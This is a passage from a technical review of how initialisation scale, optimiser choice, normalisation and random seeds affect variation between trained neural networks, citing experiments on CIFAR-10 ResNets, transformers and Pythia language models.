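The clocks give the order of magnitude of the change in D but do not guarantee that D shrinks. When Das and colleagues ran Adam on the full data from u = 1 and v = 6, D moved only from −35 to about −27 before the gradient vanished. With small batches, D reached about zero.

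In this model, all trained networks have uv = 1, so they make identical predictions for any value of D. The clocks describe how long the starting scale affects the trained weights. They imply a difference in predictions only if networks with different weights also compute different functions.

To test the clocks, Das and colleagues measured the slope of validation accuracy against σ after every pass. The slope stayed near 10 percentage points per unit of σ with low-learning-rate SGD and fell by a factor of 10 to 100 with Adam, AdamW and Muon. The slope curves for the five batch sizes roughly coincided when plotted against the matching clock instead of the number of passes, for both SGD and Adam. This is a weak test for SGD, because its curves are nearly flat and would coincide on any horizontal axis.

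The runs at other learning rates test the SGD clock better. The table gives the clock for runs without an L2 penalty and accounts for the learning rate decay in the 300-pass runs.

| Batch size | Starting learning rate | Passes | Σ η²/b | Gap in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.0003 | 26.5 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.018 | 22.8 |
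| 128 | 0.01 | 300 | 0.028 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.78 | 21.9 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 300 | 1.8 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 300 | 2.8 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 300 | 177 | 4.5 |

Sorting the runs by the clock puts the gaps in nearly the right order, although most of the gaps at other learning rates or with longer training come from a single seed per scale. Sorting by the number of passes would not work, because 5,000 passes at a low learning rate had far less effect than 300 at a high one. The last row is less reliable because training accuracy averaged only 90.8%.

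The L2 clock works less consistently. With a batch size of 128, two runs whose learning rates differed by a factor of ten had the same clock value of about 0.5 and similar gaps of 18.5 and 17.4 points. With a batch size of 16, however, two runs with a clock value of about 3.8 had gaps of 2.8 and 0.4 points. Das and colleagues themselves call the clocks an organising principle, because the derivation covers only linear networks.

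### How batch normalisation changes the meaning of σ

Batch normalisation subtracts the average of each signal over the batch and divides by its standard deviation. If all the weights that produce a signal grow by a factor of c, the signal and its standard deviation both grow by c, and the normalised signal stays the same apart from a small constant in the division. In a typical ResNet only the final layer has no normalisation after it, so σ changes the starting function only through that layer. The variance of the starting output then grows as σ², rather than as σ^(2L) for L layers of weights without normalisation. Raising σ from 0.1 to 2.5 multiplies this variance by 625, compared with about 10²⁵ for nine layers of weights without normalisation.

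The scale of a normalised layer's weights still affects how fast it learns. Multiplying the weights by c divides their gradient by c, so SGD changes them c² times more slowly relative to their size. This relative rate is the effective learning rate, and at σ = 2.5 it starts 625 times lower than at σ = 0.1. Adam's steps do not depend on the size of the gradient, so its effective learning rate starts only 25 times lower. This may largely explain why accuracy depends less on σ with Adam.

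With SGD and no weight decay, multiplying the learning rate of the normalised layers by c² would exactly cancel the effect of scaling their starting weights by c. Das and colleagues used the same nominal learning rate at every σ within each sweep, so much of their 26.5-point gap may come from the learning rate rather than the starting function. A sweep that adjusted the learning rate this way would separate the two effects.

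Normalisation also leads to a version of the SGD clock. Changing the length r of a normalised layer's weight vector does not change the output, so the gradient is perpendicular to the vector and every SGD step makes the vector longer. If G is the length of the gradient when r = 1, each step adds η²G²/r² to r², and so about 2η²G² to r⁴. The starting length r₀ stops mattering once the sum of these additions is much larger than r₀⁴. Since r₀ is proportional to σ, the clock reading needed is about 390,000 times as large at σ = 2.5 as at σ = 0.1. An L2 penalty shortens the weights, which raises the effective learning rate. It therefore mainly speeds up learning here, whereas in linear regression it removed the part of the starting weights that the data did not constrain.

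Das and colleagues also tried layer normalisation, which normalises across the signals within a single image, together with altered copies of the training images. For SGD with a batch size of 128, the gap was 15.2 points, compared with 18.9 for batch normalisation with the same altered images. The altered images made the training set harder to fit. At σ = 2.5, the networks with batch normalisation reached a training accuracy of only 76.2%, so part of the remaining gap is due to slow training.

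Evidence from language models also points to the effective learning rate. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared three runs of a 124-million-parameter model with matching effective learning rates and the same seeds. Their loss curves differed by only 0.0018 to 0.0026 on average, substantially less than those of runs that differed only in the seed for the starting weights. This comparison does not measure the spread of predictions.

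### Memorisation at large scales

*A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks* (2018) found that image classifiers with larger starting weights did worse on test images even when they had the same training error. In *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization* (2020), Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons and a sine as the nonlinear function. As they raised the σ of the first layer, test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to chance while training accuracy remained perfect.

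Their explanation is that a large σ makes the hidden layer respond to every image in an unrelated way. For inputs x and x′, they proved that the expected inner product of the hidden outputs is at most

N · exp(−σ²‖x − x′‖²/2),

where N is the width. For two images at a distance of 10, this bound is 0.61N at σ = 0.1 and about 10⁻²²N at σ = 1. A training step on one image then has almost no effect on the output for another. The result did not depend on a poor choice of learning rate, since memorisation persisted over a wide range of first-layer learning rates.

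Mehta and colleagues do not report results from repeated seeds, but infinite-width theory suggests that the spread across seeds at a test image would stay at its full untrained value if the tangent kernel between that image and every training image is close to zero. In that case Q, the factor by which training changes the prediction, is also close to zero, so each network keeps its random starting output at the test image. Unlike in ReLU networks, a large σ does not enlarge the starting function much, because the sine keeps hidden outputs between −1 and 1. It increases the final spread by preventing training from reducing it.

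With ReLU, test accuracy fell less and then levelled off. Mehta and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss function, which responds differently to large outputs. They point out that, for squared error, enlarging the labels in proportion to the output would remove the effect. This matches the experiments on the output scale α, where the outcome depends on the size of the starting function relative to the labels.

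In *Weight Initialization and Variance Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a ReLU network trained on MNIST with Adam reached poor accuracy when the standard deviation of its starting weights, σ, was below about 0.001, because its updates were too small. The experiment compared accuracy and loss across values of σ but did not measure how much predictions varied between seeds. Networks whose outputs have barely moved from near zero would agree closely, so a small spread between seeds at these scales would not mean that training had led them to the same solution.

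### Transformers

In transformers, the scale of the starting weights can change which rule a network learns. In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences that contained a number x and two symbols, each standing for an arithmetic operation. Symbol 3 means "subtract 2" and symbol 4 means "subtract 8", so the pair 3, 4 should give x − 10. The training data gave x − 6 for this pair but followed the arithmetic for 14 other pairs. The reversed pair 4, 3 never appeared in training.

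Each starting weight had a standard deviation of d^(−γ), where d is the layer's fan-in. LeCun's rule is γ = ½, and a larger γ means smaller weights. Networks with small starting weights output x − 10 for the unseen pair, which is arithmetically correct. Those with larger weights output x − 6, as if the order of the symbols did not matter. Deep networks with still larger starting weights failed even on pairs they had trained on.

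Here a large initialisation memory can coexist with almost no seed spread. Where the average accuracy for one of the two answers is close to 100%, nearly every seed gives that answer, yet at a different σ they all give the other one. The experiment does not measure how often seeds disagree near the boundary between the two. Zhang and colleagues averaged over only three seeds, and for each seed and each answer they kept the best result from nine learning rates. A similar test on GPT-2, an early language model, shows the standard deviation of accuracy over four runs. *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization* (2025) also found that small starting weights favour reasoning over memorising, but it too studies what networks learn rather than how much they differ.

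*Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (Hang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared γ = ½ with γ = 1 in language models of 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. At a width of 2,048, γ = 1 makes the starting weights 45 times smaller than γ = ½ does. Using γ = 1 reduced the validation loss by 0.05 in the smallest model but by only 0.003 in the largest.

Hang and colleagues traced part of the difference to normalisation. Their models use RMSNorm, which divides a signal by √(q + ε), where q is the signal's mean square and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. At a width of 2,048 and γ = 1, q starts at about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, well below the usual ε of 10⁻⁵, so the normalised signal has a mean square of 0.02 instead of 1. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹² reduced the loss of the largest model by about 0.038 at γ = 1, but only 0.001 at γ = ½. Changing the attention layers reduced the loss by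 a further 0.047 or so at γ = 1. With both changes, the average score on eight benchmarks was 25.0% at γ = 1 and 22.5% at γ = ½. Raising γ above 1, which makes the starting weights smaller still, increased the loss.

These models were trained with AdamW for a single pass over their data, so an Adam-type optimiser does not always remove the effect of the starting scale. The choice of γ should also affect seed spread. With γ = 1, the output weights have variance 1/d², the same as in mean-field scaling once its multiplier is included. If the signals entering the output layer are normalised, the starting output has variance of about 1/d instead of 1, which should leave much less function noise. Hang and colleagues report no repeated seeds, so their results do not test this prediction or show how large the benchmark gains are compared with ordinary variation between runs.

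### Direct measurements of disagreement

The most direct evidence on σ and seed spread comes from diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise from them. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) measured the variance of several trained models' outputs for the same noisy image, which is the seed spread, and averaged it over images and noise levels. Larger starting weights gave a larger variance after training, as theory predicts, but the result does not establish whether the variance grows as σ^(2L).

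The average squared error over seeds can also put an upper limit on the spread of predictions, because it includes that spread. A low error therefore rules out a large spread. *Disentangle Sample Size and Initialization Effect on Perfect Generalization for Single-Neuron Target* (2024) trained networks to reproduce the output of a single neuron, with 100 seeds at each σ, and found lower test error at smaller σ. The higher error at larger σ does not establish that the spread was large there, because all seeds could make the same mistake.

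Two other studies varied σ in ensembles whose members share most of their weights. *LoMETab* (2026), a study of tabular data, varied both σ and the rank of the matrices that distinguish the members. At σ = 0.1, two members disagreed on the class of at most about 1% of examples, whatever the rank. At larger σ, disagreement also depended on the rank. In regression tasks, the settings with the most disagreement did not always have the lowest error. Because the members share weights, these percentages probably do not apply to networks trained independently from different seeds.

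For each ensemble member, *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) adds a product BA of two small matrices to the weights of a transformer. Every B starts at zero and only A is random, so the scale of A does not affect the starting function. In the kernel regime, this scale would also cancel from the fully trained predictions, because it multiplies these matrices' entire contribution to the tangent kernel by a constant. In practice the scale did matter, possibly because training was incomplete or the kernel changed. The study chose a fairly large scale because it combined high accuracy with well-calibrated confidence. It does not report how much members disagreed at each scale, so it does not show whether the larger scale helped by making their predictions more diverse.

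## Repeated runs of ordinary training, including language models

Most people who train networks use a single initialisation scale σ and get a different result each time they run the same code. The seed usually sets the starting weights, the order of the training examples and any random alterations to those examples. Measuring how much of the spread comes from the starting weights requires experiments that vary one source of randomness at a time.

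### Sixty thousand runs of one recipe

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Keller Jordan trained nine-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10, letting all sources of randomness vary. Across 60,000 runs of 64 passes through the training data, test accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points. After only 4 passes, the standard deviation was 0.56 points.

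After long training, a seed's advantage on some test images barely carried over to others. Among networks trained for 64 passes, the quarter that did best on one half of the test images were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half, and the single best network was no better than average. After short training, however, networks that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other.

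The explanation is that fully trained networks make nearly independent errors on different images. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the errors were independent, 21.97% of the networks would be right on both, and the measured share was 21.83%. Independent errors across all 10,000 test images would give accuracy a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, close to the measured 0.149. From the small difference between these two figures, Jordan estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points between seeds. For networks trained for 4 passes over the data, the estimate was 0.52 points.

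Networks trained from different seeds differ more in quality on images unlike the training data. Across 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet photographs, the estimated standard deviation in quality was 0.034 points on ordinary test photographs and 0.257 points on sketches.

### Why a calibrated ensemble must disagree

Jordan also proved that some variation between runs is unavoidable if ensembles are calibrated. An ensemble is calibrated if, among the images that 30% of its networks label "cat", 30% are cats, and likewise for every other percentage and class. Jiang and co-authors had found that ensembles are approximately calibrated in practice.

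Take a task with two classes, and let q be the fraction of runs that put an image in class 1. The argument then has four steps:

1. Consider all images with the same q. By calibration, a fraction q of them belong to class 1 and the rest to class 2.
2. A random run mislabels a class-1 image with probability 1 − q and a class-2 image with probability q. The average error rate on these images is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).
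3. On any one of these images, a run is either right or wrong. The variance of this outcome over runs is q(1 − q), whichever class is correct, which is half the error rate from step 2.
4. Averaged over all values of q, the variance per image is half the overall error rate e. On a test set of n images, the expected variance of the error rate over runs is then

e/(2n) + (1 − 1/n)V,

where V is the variance of the error rate on an unlimited supply of images.

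V is small for fully trained networks, which leaves a variance of about e/(2n). With an error rate e of 5% and n = 10,000 test images, the standard deviation is 0.16 percentage points. The formula closely fitted the measured variation in 511 two-class tasks that Jordan made from CIFAR-10. With k classes, the proof gives only a lower bound of e/(nk).

By the same algebra, two runs give an image different labels with probability 2q(1 − q), so the average disagreement equals the error rate. Runs in a calibrated ensemble that makes mistakes must therefore disagree on some images. If they agreed on every image, q would always be 0 or 1, and calibration would require every answer to be right.

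The argument assumes that calibration holds and that the test images come from the population on which it holds, but neither is guaranteed. In Jordan's test, repeated runs of a regularised linear model on CIFAR-10 varied by less than 0.01 points. Because these runs vary so little yet make many mistakes, an ensemble of them cannot be calibrated.

The argument also does not specify where the randomness comes from, so it does not show that starting weights matter. If ensembles were calibrated at every σ, disagreement would depend on σ only through the average error rate. In the low-learning-rate sweep of Das and colleagues, disagreement would then rise from 15% at σ = 0.1 to 41% at σ = 2.5. It is an open question whether ensembles are calibrated at such large scales.

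### Varying one source of randomness at a time

Summers and Dinneen (2021, *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*) gave each source of randomness its own seed to separate their effects. They trained a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 500 passes through the training data, with 100 runs per setting. One source was cuDNN, a software library for graphics processors, whose fast mode gives slightly different numerical results each time.

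| What differs between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Images on which two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the examples | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random alterations of the images | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Numerical differences in cuDNN | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| Everything except the starting weights | 0.22 | 10.7% |
| Everything | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one starting weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

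Varying only the starting weights produces the full disagreement, but so does varying everything else while the starting weights stay the same. The sources therefore do not contribute separate shares that sum to the total. If they did, the first four rows would combine to a standard deviation of 0.47 points, well above the measured 0.26.

For the runs in the last row, Summers and Dinneen changed one starting weight to the next number the computer can represent, a change of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ in their example. In one such pair of runs, the accuracies differed by 0.18 points after the first pass, 2.33 after the second and 10.42 after the third. Both networks finished at about 90% accuracy, but runs of this kind disagreed on as many images as runs with entirely different starting weights.

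The result also held for a small recurrent language model, which reads text one word at a time. Two runs disagreed on 17.3% of predicted words when their starting weights were different, and on 17.7% when they differed in only one bit. For ImageNet classifiers, disagreement was 20.7% when all sources of randomness varied together and 20.6% when only one bit changed. Both figures are below the classifiers' error rate of 28.1%, so the classifiers were not perfectly calibrated.

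Jordan repeated the experiment with a different network and found that the result depends on training length. After 4 passes, varying only the starting weights gave a standard deviation of 0.38 points, compared with 0.45 when all sources varied. After 64 passes, the two figures were 0.158 and 0.160. In short training, multiplying a single starting weight by 1.001 caused a disagreement of 7.0% to 7.5%, while entirely different seeds gave about 8.5%. With 128 passes, the single-weight change gave 5.14% and different seeds gave 5.19%. The choice of starting weights therefore has some influence of its own in short training, but in long training it adds almost nothing to the variation that a tiny change causes.

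Earlier studies differ on whether starting weights or data order has the larger effect. Jordan's review cites two that found a larger effect from starting weights, one of them at a learning rate below the best value, and a third that found the opposite. A low learning rate could give the starting weights more influence by amplifying small differences less. But when Summers and Dinneen reduced their learning rate to a quarter of its original value, varying the data order still produced almost as much disagreement (11.6%) as varying the starting weights (11.7%).

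### How training amplifies small differences

Let δ be the small difference between the weights of two runs that see the same batches. After one step of gradient descent with learning rate η, the difference is approximately

(I − ηH)δ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes its curvature. In linear regression, no curvature is negative, and a stable learning rate keeps ηh below 2 for every curvature h. Each component of δ is then multiplied by a number between −1 and 1, so the difference never grows. A neural network's loss also has directions of negative curvature, in which the difference grows at every step. It grows as well wherever ηh exceeds 2.

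Repeated growth of this kind is exponential. Summers and Dinneen trained their networks with about 98 steps per pass. A difference of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ would need to grow by about 6% per step to reach 0.01 within three passes. Exponential growth stops once the two runs are so far apart that the approximation fails. The final distance then depends on the variety of solutions that training can reach, and hardly at all on the initial distance. At 6% growth per step, doubling the initial difference would make the runs reach this point 12 steps earlier, out of about 49,000 steps in total.

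Kernel theory, by contrast, predicts that a change of 10⁻¹⁰ at the start remains about that small at the end, because the trained output is a fixed linear function of the starting output. The spread of predictions grows with the variance of the starting function, as σ² in a linear model and faster in deep networks. If training instead amplifies any difference to the same final size, larger random starting weights need not produce a larger spread.

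The one-bit runs also allow a rough estimate of how much of the spread comes from the particular starting weights. By the law of total variance, the variance across seeds is the variance between runs from almost identical starts plus the variance of the average result from one start to another. One-bit changes produce only the first part, while new starting weights produce both.

Summers and Dinneen report a rank correlation ρ between the raw outputs of two runs, taken over all test images and classes. Because 1 − ρ is roughly proportional to the spread, dividing its value for one-bit changes by its value for new starting weights gives the spread from one-bit changes as a share of the spread from new starting weights.

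| Network | Disagreement, new starting weights | Disagreement, one bit | Approximate share of output spread reproduced by one bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0% |
| One convolutional hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 12.5% | 6.4% | 27% |
| One fully connected hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 24.2% | 23.4% | 93% |
| ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 | 10.7% | 10.6% | 98% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 91% |
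| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.54% | 0.30% | 19% |

For the ResNets, at most about a tenth of the spread seems to depend on a run's starting weights. The figure is about four fifths for the MNIST network, so the variance of the starting function could still matter a great deal for that network. These shares are rough because they use ranks instead of outputs, and because all the one-bit runs for a network began from one set of weights. Summers and Dinneen suggest the sensitivity depends on the combination of network, dataset and degree of overfitting.

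Wider networks disagreed less, even when their starting weights were almost identical. When Summers and Dinneen widened the ResNet-14 from one-eighth to eight times its normal width, disagreement fell from 40.8% to 3.8% when all sources of randomness varied, and from 38.0% to 3.8% when the starting weights differed by only one bit. Runs that differ by one bit start with practically the same function, so a smaller starting function cannot explain the second fall. Accuracy also improved with width, and Summers and Dinneen could not tell whether width itself or the better accuracy reduced the disagreement.

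The sensitivity persists beyond the first steps of training. Runs that were identical for the first 50 passes through the data and only then differed varied nearly as much in final accuracy as runs that differed from the start. Changing the momentum, switching to Adam or limiting the size of the gradients did not reduce this variation either.

Fine-tuning continues a network's training from weights it learned on another task. Jordan fine-tuned two versions of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. Although nearly all the starting weights were the same in every run, the larger version's accuracy would have an estimated standard deviation of 2.08 points if measured on unlimited test examples, ten times that of the smaller version.

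The scale of the starting weights, σ, still matters because it affects the curvature of the loss and the effective learning rate. These in turn affect how quickly small differences between runs grow and how varied the reachable solutions are. At a large enough output scale, a network approaches its linear model and the amplification should disappear. The one-bit experiments therefore undermine only one explanation of how σ affects the spread, that training simply passes on the variance of the starting function. Repeating them at several values of σ would show whether the final spread changes.

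Other training choices can change the variation between runs even when σ is fixed. Jordan found that removing the random alterations of the images and removing 80% of the training data each lowered average accuracy to about 87.5%, but removing the alterations produced more than 3.5 times as much variance in accuracy. Raising the learning rate from its best value of 0.5 to 1.0 increased the estimated variance in true accuracy fivefold. Experiments that compare different values of σ would need to control for such effects.

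### Fifty language models

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers ten pretraining runs of language models at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each run took 143,000 steps on the Pile, a collection of English documents with about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each new seed changed both the starting weights and the composition of the batches, so differences between the runs cannot be attributed to the starting weights alone.

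Average accuracy was similar across seeds, but the models often gave different answers to individual questions. The study measured agreement between models on multiple-choice questions using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On two sets of science questions, κ peaked at about 0.7 near training step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5 from step 10,000. With four options chosen equally often, a κ of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early peak arose because the models all began with the same wrong default answers.

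Two of the ten training runs of the 410-million-parameter model, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden jumps in training loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. With only ten runs per model size, a few such failures can account for most of the estimated variance.

The release also includes six runs with 160 million parameters, three that vary only the starting weights and three that vary only the data. Van der Wal and colleagues do not analyse these runs separately, but the runs would allow a direct comparison of the two sources of variation. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) uses the ten models with 410 million parameters to study social biases, so its comparisons also mix the effects of starting weights and data.

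### Convergence followed by divergence

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten seeds at each size to follow the spread through training. For two models that assign probabilities p and p′ to the next token s, they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σₛ p(s) log(p(s)/p′(s)),

which is zero when the two distributions are identical. They averaged it over pairs of models and 4,662 tokens of text.

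The divergence between models went through four phases. Until about step 16, all models gave nearly equal probability to every token, and the divergence hardly changed. It then fell sharply until step 256, as the models learned how common each token is. Between steps 256 and 2,000 it rose sharply, as they began to use context in different ways. After that it declined slowly, though more quickly in larger models. The smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started.

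Much of the final spread thus developed after a period in which the models closely agreed. This is hard to explain as a remnant of the starting function and fits amplification better, although the different batches could also have driven the models apart. The divergence rose while every model improved at predicting text, so models can get better on average without agreeing more.

Agreement also depended on the token. After training, models from different seeds made similar predictions on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the", but their predictions on rare tokens differed more than before training. The five seeds for the largest models include seed 3, one of the two unstable runs. It is in four of the ten possible pairs, so it may have increased the measured divergence at that size.

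### What remains of the starting function

Two related studies vary only the starting weights. In *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a trained language model still resembles its own untrained version. They trained 12-layer models from four seeds on the same roughly 10 billion tokens in the same order.

Their method feeds random inputs to two models and finds the output positions with the lowest average values in both. At each of these positions, it computes the rank correlation between the two models' outputs over the inputs. It then checks whether the correlations are higher than those between random numbers. Every trained model matched its own starting weights, with p-values below 0.01, and the method found no match between models from different seeds.

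The remaining resemblance to the starting function is detectable but extremely weak. In one model followed through training, the correlation on random inputs levelled off at about 0.006, which corresponds to less than 0.01% of the variance. The seed spread could still be large, because two models can lose all resemblance to their starting functions and still make different predictions.

In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave untrained transformers random sequences and recorded which token each model rated most likely. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, an even spread would give each token 0.002% of the predictions. In a GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion parameters, one token received 6.35% of them with one seed, and a different token received 10.20% with another. In a small LLaMA-style model, the most common token received less than 0.1%, so how strongly an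 untrained model favors one token depends heavily on its design.

The mechanism follows from the covariance K of a wide ReLU layer. For σ = 1 and inputs of length one, K was 0.5 for identical inputs and 0.159 for inputs at right angles. The outputs for two unrelated tokens therefore have a correlation of 0.159/0.5 = 1/π, or about 0.32, because ReLU outputs are never negative and share a common average. Li and colleagues measured 0.31. An untrained attention layer then roughly averages the T tokens in a sequence. This keeps the shared part and divides the variance of the rest by T, so the correlation between two unrelated sequences becomes

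(1/π)/(1/π + (1 − 1/π)/T) = T/(T + π − 1),

or 0.98 for 128 tokens. The untrained model thus gives nearly the same output for every input, and the seed determines which tokens that output favours.

Much of the initial spread in such a model's predictions comes from a preference for certain tokens that hardly depends on the input. Training can remove this preference as the model learns how common each token is, which may help explain why the Pythia models converged so sharply in their first few hundred steps.

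Even so, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, found that models trained on the same data can be told apart by the text they generate, even when they differ only in random seed.

### Why repeated runs at one scale cannot show the effect of σ

All these language-model studies compare seeds without treating σ as a variable. Even a perfect experiment that changed only the seed for the starting weights, at one σ, would give a single value for the spread, which is compatible with a spread that grows as a high power of σ and with one that does not depend on σ at all. Comparing model sizes does not isolate the effect of σ either, because width, depth and the quality of the predictions change together, and so does the variance of the starting weights if the initialisation rule ties it to width.
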